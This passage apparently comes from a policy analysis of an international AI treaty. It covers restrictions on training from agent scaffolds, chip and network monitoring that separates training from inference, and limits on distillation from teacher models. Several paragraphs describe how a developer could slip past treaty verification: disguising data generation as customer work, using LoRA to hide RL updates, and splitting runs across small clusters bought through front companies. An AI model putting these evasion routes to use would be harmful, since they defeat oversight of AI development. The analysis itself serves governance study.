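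A ban on scaffold engineering would be very disruptive, because almost every company that uses AI agents writes some of its own scaffolding. Regulators could more easily restrict only the methods for training on scaffolds' output. Such a rule would cover the reviewing method in *Harness-Zero*, for example, but not the scaffold it copies from. It would apply at the point where a gain becomes part of the weights.

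The treaty's monitoring would catch this kind of distillation only in large projects. It starts at 10²² FLOP, and even the fine-tuning in *Marathoner* stayed below that. The basic methods are also already public, so a research ban could slow further improvements, but people would still know how to run the distillation loop.

### Monitoring chips

The treaty's inspectors can use network traffic to distinguish training from running existing models, because training needs much more communication between chips.

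When a developer trains a large model, each group of chips holds a copy of it and works on different examples. After every step, the groups combine the weight changes they computed so that the copies stay identical. For a model with 50 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each group must send roughly 100 gigabytes per step. With four million tokens per step, one round of weight updates in the large case takes 12,500 steps. If each group's connection to the others carried one gigabit per second, the exchanges alone would take almost four months.

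Generating agent runs needs no such exchange, because each group can work on its own tasks. The ten million attempts in a round total about 2,000 gigabytes of text, which a single connection of that speed could carry in less than five hours. Inspectors could therefore slow the links between groups enough to make large training runs impractical, while still letting a company serve its customers from the same chips.

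The same restriction would not stop a developer from producing training data. An agent that repairs a program for a customer uses the chips and the network the same way as one that repairs it for a training set. The million runs the developer keeps take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would have to find out who requested the work and what happened to the records afterwards, either by looking at customers' private data or by trusting the company's account.

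RL is easier to notice than rejection sampling, which needs new weights only once per round. In RL, the chips that generate attempts need fresh weights as training proceeds, and a steady flow of 100-gigabyte updates into a supposed inference centre would be suspicious. A developer could make RL much less conspicuous by using LoRA, because only the small set of added weights would have to cross the network.

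Splitting the work would also weaken the treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Generating the runs takes most of the computing time, and separate clusters can share that work without a fast connection. Fifty clusters of 16 chips could generate the runs in about six days, and one of them could then do the training in about six weeks. The treaty's best defence is tracking chip sales. Each cluster would cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, and a buyer collecting 800 chips through fifty fronts would run a serious risk of discovery. The treaty would also restrict research that undermines verification, which would presumably include methods for training over slow networks.

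### Controlling access to teachers

Companies could also try to stop others from learning from their models. In 2026 this became a political dispute, with accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models on a large scale. Restricting access would address the part of the loop that transfers existing abilities to a weaker model. It could protect a frontier company's lead even when the weaker model's own training uses far too little compute to reach any threshold.

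A company that sells access to a model can limit how much each customer uses, verify who its customers are and look for groups of accounts sending similar requests. These measures might expose a project like *Marathoner*, whose teacher probably made about 159,000 attempts at programming tasks. They would be much less likely to expose one like *Harness-Zero*, which collected only 1,641 reviewed runs, because a software team could produce that many in its normal work. Stricter limits would burden large honest customers first, because their traffic looks most like that of a distillation project.

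Hiding the teacher's written reasoning seems a more promising defence, at least against simple imitation, since the *SERA* student scored lower without it. But a reviewer that only corrects a student's actions can still teach it a lot, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in *Harness-Zero*. Customers also have a legitimate use for the reasoning, which helps them find out why an agent made a mistake.

Access controls stop working once a capable teacher's weights are public. *SERA* used such teachers, so it could generate as many runs as its budget allowed without anyone's permission. A student trained on an open model's runs would at first stay behind the best closed models, but it would improve whenever someone published a better teacher. A developer who trains a model on its own scaffolded runs doesn't need access to anyone else's model.
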